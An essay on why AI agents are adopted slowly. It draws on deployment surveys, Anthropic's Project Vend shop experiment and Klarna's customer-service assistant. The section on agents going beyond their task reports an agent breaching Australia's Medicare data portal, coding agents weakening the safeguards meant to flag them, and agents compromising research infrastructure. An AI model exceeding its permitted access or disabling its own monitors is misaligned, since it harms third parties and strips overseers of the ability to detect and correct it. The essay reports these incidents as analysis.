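Agents have spread more slowly elsewhere than among OpenAI's researchers, who are about as favourable a group of users as possible. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey from the middle of that year, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun to experiment with them. No more than 10% said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in any single function, such as finance or marketing.

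Agents do more coding than any other kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's models in early 2026. Customer service, sales, finance and online trade each made up a few per cent at most. These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic is especially popular with programmers, so the share of coding across all agents is probably lower.

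Most of that use was supervised. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of irreversible actions is low partly because businesses are cautious and give agents work where a mistake can be undone. This limits the damage from errors and lets businesses use agents that would be too unreliable for other work.

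Teams that run agents in their products limit them in similar ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in detail. Of the agents in production, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The practitioners said reliability was their biggest difficulty. These agents are now a generation or more old, but as the cost calculation would predict, when people can't trust an agent over a long task, they split the task into short pieces and check the work between them.

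### A shop run by an agent

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose products, find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and avoid going bankrupt. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, did the physical work.

Claudius could do many parts of the job, such as finding suppliers of unusual products and refusing requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Staff talked it into discounts. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, and so qualified for the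 employee discount, it announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It once claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

The job was hard because nobody had listed in advance everything a shopkeeper must not do, and the customers enjoyed finding what had been left out. None of the decisions in this list was hard by itself. A program could easily have blocked a sale below cost, for example.

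In the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers, and required it to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the added procedures. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it was built on the same kind of model as Claudius and had the same tendency to please.

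The improved shop still needed people to step in. Claudius was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price set in advance, which US law has banned since 1958, until a staff member pointed this out. It also offered someone a security guard job at less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic put a version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

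Project Vend supports both sides of the argument about broader tasks. A job that had gone badly was going fairly well within a year, so steady improvement can extend to open-ended work. But much of the gain came from people who watched the agent fail and wrote a rule to prevent each failure. Those rules are specific to shops, and a company that wanted an agent to manage a warehouse would have to work out its own. The models involved are also old, and a current one might need fewer rules.

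### Klarna's customer service

Customer service falls between coding and running a shop. Most requests are routine, and a company can soon see whether a customer comes back with the same problem. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time staff, and that customers solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

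In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

Klarna dropped its plan to do without people, but it never switched the assistant off. Many commentators nonetheless took the change as proof that AI had failed at customer service. By late 2025 Klarna credited the assistant with the work of 853 staff, more than before. An average response time doesn't show what happens to a customer whose account someone has emptied, and a few such cases can cost a payments company more than thousands of quick answers save. The assistant now handles routine cases and passes the rest to people. This works only if the assistant or the customer can tell which cases need a person, and Klarna's customers can do so by asking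 for one.

### When an agent goes beyond its task

An agent's errors can affect people other than its user, though the calculation at the start assumed that the user bears the consequences. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

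A test of whether the agent completed its task would not have counted any of this as a failure, and the company running the agent would not have seen the harm in its own accounts. The three-month delay suggests another weakness in the usual defence that people can step in when an agent goes wrong, since they can do so only if they know about the problem.

Wider permissions also make checking harder. An agent that can edit files can often edit the software that monitors it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. A company that budgets for a $20 check has to be sure that the agent can't switch it off.

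Incidents can also disrupt the operator's own work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It later added restrictions that required work on its Astra model to move to more secure environments. Most of the computing power went to other models in the meantime, so total use hardly fell, but the teams had to rebuild their workflows.

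### Whether adoption is merely slow

Optimists reasonably attribute the low deployment figures to companies adopting every technology more slowly than it improves. Some causes of delay don't depend on how reliable an agent is. A bank may need a year to approve new software and longer to connect it to systems from the 1990s. Managers have to decide who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, and staff have to learn what to ask for.

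The best evidence for this comes from people who face few such obstacles. OpenAI's researchers have the newest agents and work with the people who build them, yet at the start of 2026 the median researcher used them modestly. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few were comfortable using many agents at once, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. By October, more than two-thirds regularly ran four or more at a time. The median value of daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because researchers moved to more expensive models.

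Anthropic's data on Claude Code support the same conclusion. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because this growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic inferred that its models could already work more independently than people let them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching for problems instead of approving each step.

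Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI examined why so many tasks that take people ten minutes or an hour remain unautomated, and acknowledged that some people underuse AI. It put more weight on three other causes: horizons measured in one field don't apply to another, many jobs need much higher reliability than 50%, and tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. For example, writing an email takes a few minutes, but knowing what to put in it may depend on a conversation in the corridor.

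Slow adoption also doesn't easily explain Klarna, which adopted early and then partly withdrew, or the shop, where Claudius had full control of the business. A company deciding what to do now would learn more from a short trial on its own work than from either explanation. If staff redo little of what the agent produces but still check everything, habit is probably holding them back. If they redo half of it, a faster approval process would give them the same errors sooner.
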